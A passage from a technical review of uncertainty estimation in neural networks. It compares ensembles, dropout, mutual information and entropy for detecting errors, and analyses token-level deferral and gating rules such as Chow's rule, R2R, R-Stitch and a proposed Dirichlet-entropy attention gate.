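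An ensemble can also be a poor choice because its members perform badly. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) fine-tuned MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, to answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then tested it on 861 questions about X-rays from a different source.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | Share answered at a 5% error rate |
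|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 91.4% | 0.862 | 88.5% |
| Dropout, ten passes | 91.6% | 0.856 | 88.4% |
| Five LoRA adapters | 72.6% | 0.751 | 23.8% |

The adapters differed only in their random seeds, yet their accuracies on the new X-rays ranged from 52% to 92%. Because the ensemble averaged them equally, the weak ones made the combined predictions worse. On X-rays from the training source, the ensemble was the most accurate method, and its area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.030, compared with 0.060 for a single pass. Dropout made almost no difference because it affected only the adapter, at a rate of 5%, and produced a mutual information of just 0.0001 nats.

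One temperature fitted on labelled data may be enough to improve calibration. It lowered the single model's calibration error on the new X-rays from 0.111 to 0.036. Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found in *UAT-LITE* that, on familiar data, temperature scaling calibrated BERT classifiers better than dropout sampling did.

### Token-level disagreement in language models

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, created disagreement inside a single model. At a layer about 60% of the way through the network, they switched off each attention head (one of the layer's parallel units) with a probability of 15% and recomputed the next-token probabilities for an answer the model had already written. They did this 40 times, calculated the mutual information at every token, and averaged it over the answer.

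They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the datasets include a passage that contains the answer, but the version of TriviaQA they used doesn't, so the model must rely on memory. The score below is the prediction-rejection ratio averaged over the four models, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one.

| Signal | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
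| Probability of the whole answer | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Average token entropy | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Average mutual information | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Mutual information, adjusted for meaning | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Mutual information beat token entropy in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset when the models were given a passage, but lost for all four models without one. Kim and colleagues had predicted this difference, because masking attention tests whether an answer depends on a fragile connection to the passage, and attention matters less for facts stored in other parts of the network.

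Kim and colleagues multiply each token's mutual information by 1 − A, where A measures how similar the likely tokens are across masked versions, to discount harmless differences such as "sleep" and "sleeping". The adjusted score did better than the unadjusted one in 14 of the 16 combinations. But 1 − A also rises when every version spreads its probability over the same set of unrelated tokens. It would be 0.5 for the undecided ensemble above, with its two unrelated options, and close to 0 for an ensemble that confidently agreed. The adjustment therefore adds some total uncertainty to the score, which may account for part of the improvement.

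Disagreement did add information that confidence lacked. On questions with a passage, it identified confident answers that changed easily under masking, and rejecting these roughly halved the error rate among the answers that a confidence filter had kept. But if every layer takes the same amount of computation, rerunning the last 40% of the network 40 times takes about 17 times as much as scoring the answer once.

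This experiment also suggests a better way to use a Dirichlet over attention mechanisms. A router like Ferrari's could draw several mixtures for the same token, run the rest of the network with each, and measure how much the next-token predictions differ. That would show whether the choice of mixture affects the prediction, which the Dirichlet's entropy doesn't measure. But it would lose the entropy's main advantage, which is that it needs only one pass.

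### Finding unfamiliar and corrupted inputs

The methods rank differently at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, networks trained on ImageNet had to detect images of textures and of plants and animals from another collection. The Laplace approximation had an AUROC of 0.821 and the deep ensemble 0.820, versus 0.779 for a single model. Dropout didn't help (0.780), and the evidential network was worse (0.743). For unfamiliar images that more closely resembled the training classes, the Laplace approximation and the deep ensemble beat the single model by less than 0.01.

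The Laplace approximation was therefore better than a single model at detecting unfamiliar images, although it was worse at selective prediction on ImageNet.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found that mutual information was the best of several epistemic measures for detecting unfamiliar images. It is less clear whether mutual information beats total entropy. Turkoglu and colleagues compared the two using CIFAR-100 as familiar data and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar. Mutual information did slightly better than total entropy for the deep ensemble (0.825 vs. 0.819) but worse for the singular value ensemble (0.827 vs. 0.839). They concluded that mutual information becomes the more informative score for this task, but only the deep ensemble's results support that.

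In their data, thresholds also don't transfer between ensembles. The deep ensemble's average mutual information was 0.110 on familiar images, while the singular value ensemble's was 0.026 on unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 0.05, which lies between these averages, would miss most of the unfamiliar images that the second ensemble could detect and reject many images that the first handles well.

The evidence for ensemble disagreement is stronger when the task is to detect tampered input. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) tests whether uncertainty can distinguish questions given with a clean passage from those given with a corrupted one. Averaged over three models and two datasets, AUROC was 0.63 for a single model's entropy, 0.79 for the total entropy of an ensemble of five LoRA adapters, and 0.81 for the ensemble's mutual information. Most of the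 gain came from using an ensemble, though mutual information beat total entropy in five of the six comparisons. The test does not directly measure error detection, since a model can answer correctly from memory despite a corrupted passage.

### Why total uncertainty tends to rank errors better

Total uncertainty covers both ambiguity and ignorance, either of which can cause a mistake, while mutual information leaves out ambiguity. Turkoglu and colleagues explain their results this way, and the three-member example illustrates it.

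If the average predictions are calibrated, the undecided ensemble is wrong 50% of the time and the divided one 37% of the time. Mutual information is higher for the divided ensemble, so it ranks the two in the wrong order. With 1,000 inputs of each type, total entropy would have an AUROC of 0.57 for detecting errors, and mutual information would have an AUROC of 0.43.

The order would reverse if the divided ensemble's preferred option were right only 45% of the time. Its average prediction would then be overconfident, and the disagreement would indicate this. This agrees with Hoarau's result that the spread of a distribution helps predict errors only where its mean is miscalibrated. Total uncertainty should therefore be the better error signal on familiar data, where calibration is usually better, while disagreement can add more where the model is confidently wrong.

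*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) groups answers by how uncertain a language model is on its own. Among the answers with low uncertainty, disagreement with other models was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference shrank as the model's own uncertainty rose. Disagreement therefore makes more sense as a second check on confident predictions than as a replacement for confidence.

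Total uncertainty did well even in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next. On one of Hofman and colleagues' datasets, choosing examples by a deep ensemble's total uncertainty led to an average accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 78.3% when choosing by the epistemic part. Active learning should be the task best suited to epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to identify what a model could learn from more data.

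### Errors that every member shares

If three models trained on the same text all give "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia, their confidence is high, their entropy is low and their mutual information is zero. A Dirichlet fitted to their predictions would be sharply peaked on the wrong answer. LoRA and singular value ensembles are especially prone to this because every member starts from the same trained weights and can inherit the same errors.

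Even separately developed models share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar pattern between GPT-4.1 and Claude models on difficult science questions, with high confidence on the shared wrong answers. But only 12 questions had a shared wrong answer, and the result wasn't statistically significant. In either study, flawed questions or answer keys could produce apparent shared errors.

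Computer code may be an exception. In an example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that all left out the last item of a count, so comparing them gave no warning. The paper finds that different models often don't share such bugs, so comparing programs from several models can expose them. The benefit of an ensemble depends on how independent its members' mistakes are, which seems to vary by task.

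*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study in which both output-based and ensemble-based uncertainty estimates were close to random at finding errors on ambiguous questions. When a question has several acceptable answers, ensemble members can disagree without any of them being wrong.

Signals from inside the network might detect some errors that can't be detected from its outputs. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small Qwen model gives the same wrong answer to a mathematics question each time it is sampled, while its internal state resembles those found when it is uncertain. Finding the direction in the internal state that indicates uncertainty usually requires training a detector on examples labelled as right or wrong, which neither softmax confidence nor an ensemble needs.

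## Using uncertainty to defer or gate individual tokens

A system can defer an uncertain token to a stronger model or a person, or it can gate the token, which means choosing how much computation the token gets within the same network. Either is worthwhile when the errors avoided or the improvement in output justifies the extra resources used. Both decisions require comparing two options, but an uncertainty score usually describes only one of them.

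### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs L and deferring a token costs c. If a small model has a probability e₁ of being wrong about a token, keeping its output has an expected cost of e₁L. If the stronger option has a probability e₂ of being wrong, deferring has an expected cost of c + e₂L. Deferring is therefore better when

e₁ − e₂ > c/L

If the stronger option is never wrong, this becomes e₁ > c/L. This is Chow's rule (C. Chow, 1970), under which the system defers a token when its probability of error exceeds the penalty for deferring divided by the penalty for an error. If an error is ten times as bad as a deferral, the system should defer every token with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

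Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove the general rule for two classifiers in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* They also show that ranking inputs by the first model's probability of error is still optimal if the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every input.

The ranking can fail when the stronger option is unsure about the same tokens. Suppose the small model has a 60% chance of getting an obscure date wrong and the large model has a 58% chance. On a step of arithmetic, the chances are 30% and 5%. Deferring lowers the chance of an error by 2 percentage points on the date and 25 on the arithmetic, but Chow's rule gives priority to the date. Some uncertain tokens don't need correcting, such as Ma and colleagues' example of a comma that many other words could have replaced.

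The number of errors a signal catches therefore overstates its benefit. In the earlier example of deferring 100 of 1,000 tokens, a signal with an AUROC of 0.75 caught 17 errors. If the stronger model corrects half of them and gets 2% of the other 83 tokens wrong, the total number of errors falls by only about 7. Deferral is then worthwhile only if the penalty for deferring a token is less than about 7% of the penalty for an error.

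Jitkrittum and colleagues tested deferral between two image classifiers, the first trained on every ImageNet class and the second on all the dog breeds but few other images. Deferring the first classifier's least confident predictions sent the second many images that it classified poorly. A small network did better, using only the first classifier's output to predict when the second would be right and the first wrong. It also helped when some training labels were random, because it learned not to defer images that neither classifier could label. When both classifiers had learned all the classes well, however, simple confidence was about as good. In one test, the small network fitted its training data closely but failed on new images.

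In *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024), Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues apply the general rule to single tokens. They estimate a model's chance of error as 1 minus its softmax confidence. When quality is measured by log loss, they suggest estimating that loss with the entropy of the next-token distribution. Both estimates are exact when the model's probabilities are the true ones. The entropy of a Dirichlet over mixture weights estimates neither the chance of error nor the log loss, so it would need calibrating on labelled tokens before use in Chow's rule.

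### Ferrari's gate and its cost

Ferrari's gate would run only the top-weighted attention mechanism when a token's U (the differential entropy of its Dirichlet) is below a threshold η. Otherwise, it would run all three. The paper lists this gate as planned but untested work, but its compute settings show how often the gate would have to run a single mechanism.

Relative to full attention, linear attention costs 0.15, local attention 0.30 and all three together 1.45. If a share s of the tokens uses linear attention alone and the rest run everything, the average cost is

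0.15s + 1.45(1 − s)

This is below 1.0 only when s is above 0.45/1.30, so about 35% of tokens must take the path that uses the least compute before the gate saves anything compared with full attention throughout. If those tokens used local attention instead, the figure would be 39%. Running full attention alone on a token saves nothing.

Ferrari's projected compute of 25.1% assumes that no token runs all three mechanisms. With the gate, 92% of tokens would have to use linear attention alone to reach that figure. The projection also uses average weights, while the gate would use the largest weight for each token. If a router gave every token weights of 0.1 for full, 0.8 for linear and 0.1 for local attention, the projected compute would be 25%, but the gate would never select full attention alone.

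Ferrari's target for the finished system is at least 30% less computation on sequences of 4,000 tokens or more, with a loss at most 0.5 nats higher on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia text. The computation target would require at least 58% of tokens to take the path that uses the least computation. The loss limit is lenient, since an increase of 0.5 nats raises perplexity by 65%.

Actual savings may also differ from what these fixed compute values imply. Full attention requires computation that grows faster with text length than the other two do, so skipping it saves less on short texts. Full attention at a later token also uses stored information about every earlier token, including those that skipped it, so the network must still do some of the computation for skipped tokens.

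### Which tokens the gate would choose

The gate could also assign a single mechanism to the wrong tokens. The table shows its decisions for three possible posteriors at a threshold of −2.

| Posterior (full, linear, local) | Average weights | U (nats) | What runs | Weight dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.11, 0.96, 0.81) | 0.06, 0.51, 0.43 | −6.7 | Linear only | 49% |
| (20, 20, 20) | 0.33 each | −2.9 | One of the three | 67% |
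| (4, 1, 1) | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | −1.6 | All three | None |

For the first token, the small network adds only 0.1 to each prior parameter, which is almost no evidence. U is low because the prior parameter for full attention is close to zero. The gate drops local attention, which has 43% of the weight, although there is no evidence from the token that linear attention alone is enough.

For the second token, the evidence strongly supports a tie among three mechanisms, so choosing one discards two thirds of an even blend. For the third token, one mechanism is the clear favourite, but all three still run. Lowering the threshold to −4 would protect the second token's blend but would not protect the first token.

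Dropping even a low-weight mechanism can be harmful if its output differs from that of the remaining one, and U doesn't measure that difference. The gate needs an estimate of how much the prediction would change if the network ran one mechanism instead of three.

The proposed training schedule also has a problem. According to a comment in Ferrari's code, the threshold η falls during training. If the values of U stayed the same, this would move tokens from one mechanism to all three, but the text describes the opposite transition.

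### Early exit and sparse computation

Early exit varies the number of layers used for each token. The network turns the vector at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities and skips the remaining layers if its confidence is high enough. In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) cite 2022 work by Schuster and colleagues that uses this variation in difficulty between tokens to decode easy ones quickly.

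Low confidence doesn't always justify running more layers. If two candidate tokens each have a probability of 0.5 at layer 10 and would still have it at layer 40, the extra 30 layers don't change the output. A better exit rule would predict whether the remaining layers will change the output.

*Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring this kind of effect. It gives each vocabulary token a score for how safely that token can take a faster path that skips part of the feed-forward computation. The scores come from a separate dataset, and a held-out set determines the threshold. Looking up a score takes almost no time, but a token gets the same path in every context, so a number in a medical dose would be treated like the same number in a page reference.

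### Deferring single tokens to a larger model

Narasimhan and colleagues tested token-level deferral between two T5 language models with 77 million and 800 million parameters. In the simplest version, the small model produces each token, and the large model replaces it if the small model's confidence is too low.

They also tested a faster setup based on speculative decoding, in which the small model drafts five tokens and the large model checks them in parallel. Because the large model processes every draft, the rule can compare the two models' confidence. The table gives the speed relative to the large model alone, at settings that match the large model's quality.

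| Rule | English–German translation | XSum summaries | CNN/DailyMail summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's confidence, one token at a time | 1.03× | 0.93× | 1.40× |
| Small model's confidence, parallel checking | 1.43× | 1.04× | 1.41× |
| Difference in confidence, parallel checking | 1.79× | 1.17× | 1.75× |

The last two rows use the same execution method, so the improvement comes from comparing the two models. This supports the theory, but the comparison requires running the large model on every draft. A signal meant to avoid that has to predict the difference between the models without the large model's output.

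### Entropy thresholds and trained rules

*R-Stitch* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares an entropy threshold with a trained rule on mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model starts each solution. When the entropy of its next-token distribution exceeds a threshold, a larger model replaces the token and continues until its own entropy falls to the threshold or below. The threshold applies to entropy divided by its maximum, so for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a threshold of 0.02 corresponds to about 0.24 nats.

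The trained version considers only tokens with entropy above 0.001. A small router takes the current model's internal state as input and chooses which model continues. The router's training reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and correct answers earn less the longer they take. The router can therefore learn when switching models helps, not just when the current model is uncertain.

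The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with up to 16,000 tokens per solution. The columns refer to the size of the larger model.

| Method | 7B: accuracy | 7B: time | 14B: accuracy | 14B: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 59.1% | 125 s | 64.9% | 169 s |
| Entropy threshold of 0.001 | 62.8% | 115 s | 64.9% | 136 s |
| Entropy threshold of 0.02 | 59.6% | 63 s | 56.7% | 61 s |
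| Trained router | 62.0% | 53 s | 63.7% | 78 s |

With the 7B model, the trained router was faster and more accurate than the entropy threshold of 0.02. With the 14B model, the router took 17 seconds longer but was 7 percentage points more accurate. The same entropy threshold preserved accuracy with one model but greatly reduced it with the other.

Entropy still gave a better trade-off between accuracy and time than choosing tokens at random, and Chen and colleagues found higher entropy just before the first token that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Some of the combined system's gains over the larger model alone come from the small model's shorter solutions, which are less likely to reach the length limit, rather than from choosing the right tokens.

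In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) show how much the training target matters. They had a 32-billion-parameter model write solutions, and compared each token with the one a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have chosen. Where the two differed, the large model continued from each choice to the end of the sentence, and a third model judged whether the difference changed the meaning or reasoning. The models chose different tokens 10.8% of the time, but the difference mattered for only 4.9% of all tokens. More than half of the disagreements were harmless, such as "let us" instead of "let's".

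Fu and colleagues trained a router to predict where the small and large models would differ in ways that mattered. It sent 11–15% of tokens to the large model and averaged 46% accuracy on mathematics, science and coding questions, compared with 10% for the small model alone and 50% for the large model alone. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the average time per problem was 218 seconds with the router and 498 seconds with the large model alone.

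A router retrained to predict every disagreement between the two models scored 40% on AIME, down from 55%, even though it sent more tokens to the large model (14.4%, up from 12.4%). A router that identifies where two models differ may still waste many of its calls to the large model if it doesn't identify which differences matter.

Uncertainty was a useful input to this router. The small model's average entropy was 3.8 times as high on the tokens that mattered as on the others, and removing its output scores from the router's inputs lowered AIME accuracy to 47%. However, the labels use the large model's reasoning as the standard, so the router doesn't learn to avoid the large model's mistakes.

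Entropy thresholds can also fail completely. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small models gave very short answers, such as "A" or "Yes", with a probability above 0.999 on every token. Entropy was close to zero for right and wrong answers alike, and the calibrated threshold fell to zero. The models in *R-Stitch* wrote out long solutions, which gave entropy more opportunity to vary.

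### Deferring whole answers

A system can also use token scores to decide whether to defer a complete answer to a larger model. This is simpler to run because the larger model starts again from the prompt, but the system first has to combine the scores.

Gupta and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with FLAN-T5 models. Adding up the tokens' log probabilities led the system to defer too many long answers, because of the length bias described earlier. Averaging them could overcorrect, leading the system to defer too many short answers.

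They then tried quantiles, such as the lowest token probability in an answer or the value that separates the lowest 40% from the rest, to avoid hiding a few very uncertain tokens among many predictable ones. No single quantile worked best on every task. A trained rule that used many quantiles was the most consistent, and adding information from the models' internal layers improved it further. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) compared six fixed ways of combining token scores and found that the 40% quantile was competitive. Using Dirichlet entropy to defer answers would require combining it across routed layers as well as tokens.

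### Saved computation and saved time

Sending fewer tokens to a large model doesn't guarantee a faster system. In *TokenRouter*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of several token-level methods, including R2R. The table gives these speeds in tokens per second.

| System | One request at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 40 | 145 |
| Original R2R software | 55 | 90 |
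| R2R with redesigned software | 106 | 245 |

The original software was faster than the large model for one request but slower for four. Modern systems process several requests together, and token-level deferral disrupts this because different requests need different models at the same step. The redesigned software runs each model independently and briefly holds requests so that it can process them in larger groups.

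Even with the new software, another method, Co-LLM, produced 76 tokens per second, compared with 135 for its large model, although it finished each request sooner, in 11.5 seconds instead of 13.4. Ferrari's gate could have similar difficulties, because neighbouring tokens in the same layer might need different attention mechanisms. A count of arithmetic operations wouldn't include the time spent sorting and regrouping the tokens.

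### A test for gating on Dirichlet entropy

To test whether U is useful for gating, researchers could run a trained router on held-out text. For each token and layer, they would compute the next-token loss once with all three mechanisms and once with only the top one, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The reduction in loss from using all three is the benefit of the extra computation. If U is a good gating signal, this benefit should be small when U is low and larger when U is high. They would then need to run the complete gated model, because changing one token's vector also affects later predictions.

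Researchers should choose the threshold on separate calibration text and fix it before looking at the test results. The baselines should include routing entropy, the largest average weight and a random gate with the same budget. Softmax confidence is also an essential baseline, but the network computes it only after its last layer, too late to gate the current token's attention. A fair comparison could use the confidence at the previous token or an estimate from an intermediate layer.

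Every method should also be compared using the same amount of computation. Suppose the limit is 0.60 of the computation used by full attention, and tokens with a single mechanism use 0.20 on average. The gate would then have to give a single mechanism to 68% of tokens. Within the same limit, a much simpler model could use full attention in 53% of its layers and linear attention in the rest. If the gate can't beat that model, its per-token decisions aren't worth the added complexity. *EntropyMoE* (2026) illustrates the need for this comparison. Routing pieces of text to experts by entropy improved results among sparse models, but the experiments didn't establish an advantage over a dense model with the same amount of computation.

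The test also needs enough text to detect small differences. If the difference in loss between two gates has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats per token, detecting an average difference of 0.005 nats at two standard errors takes about 14,400 independent tokens. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the test would need more tokens than this, and they should come from many documents.

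Ferrari's design uses a constant of 0.01 to keep the prior parameters positive. Researchers could quickly check the gate by lowering this constant to 0.001 while leaving the network's increments the same. This hardly affects the average weights, so it should hardly affect the gate's decisions. If the change moves many tokens across the threshold, U is sensitive to an arbitrary setting.

Using U for deferral would require a different label, one that marks the tokens the current model gets wrong and the stronger model gets right. Researchers could fit one deferral rule using softmax confidence and routing entropy and a second that adds U, then compare how many errors each prevents when both defer the same share of new tokens. U would be worth including only if the second rule prevents more errors.

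Finally, researchers should repeat the tests on different data, such as code or much longer documents, without changing the threshold, and measure resource use again as well as quality. In the example with a budget of 0.60, if the share of tokens using a single mechanism fell from 68% to 40% on the new data, resource use would rise to 0.95 and nearly all the saving would disappear.
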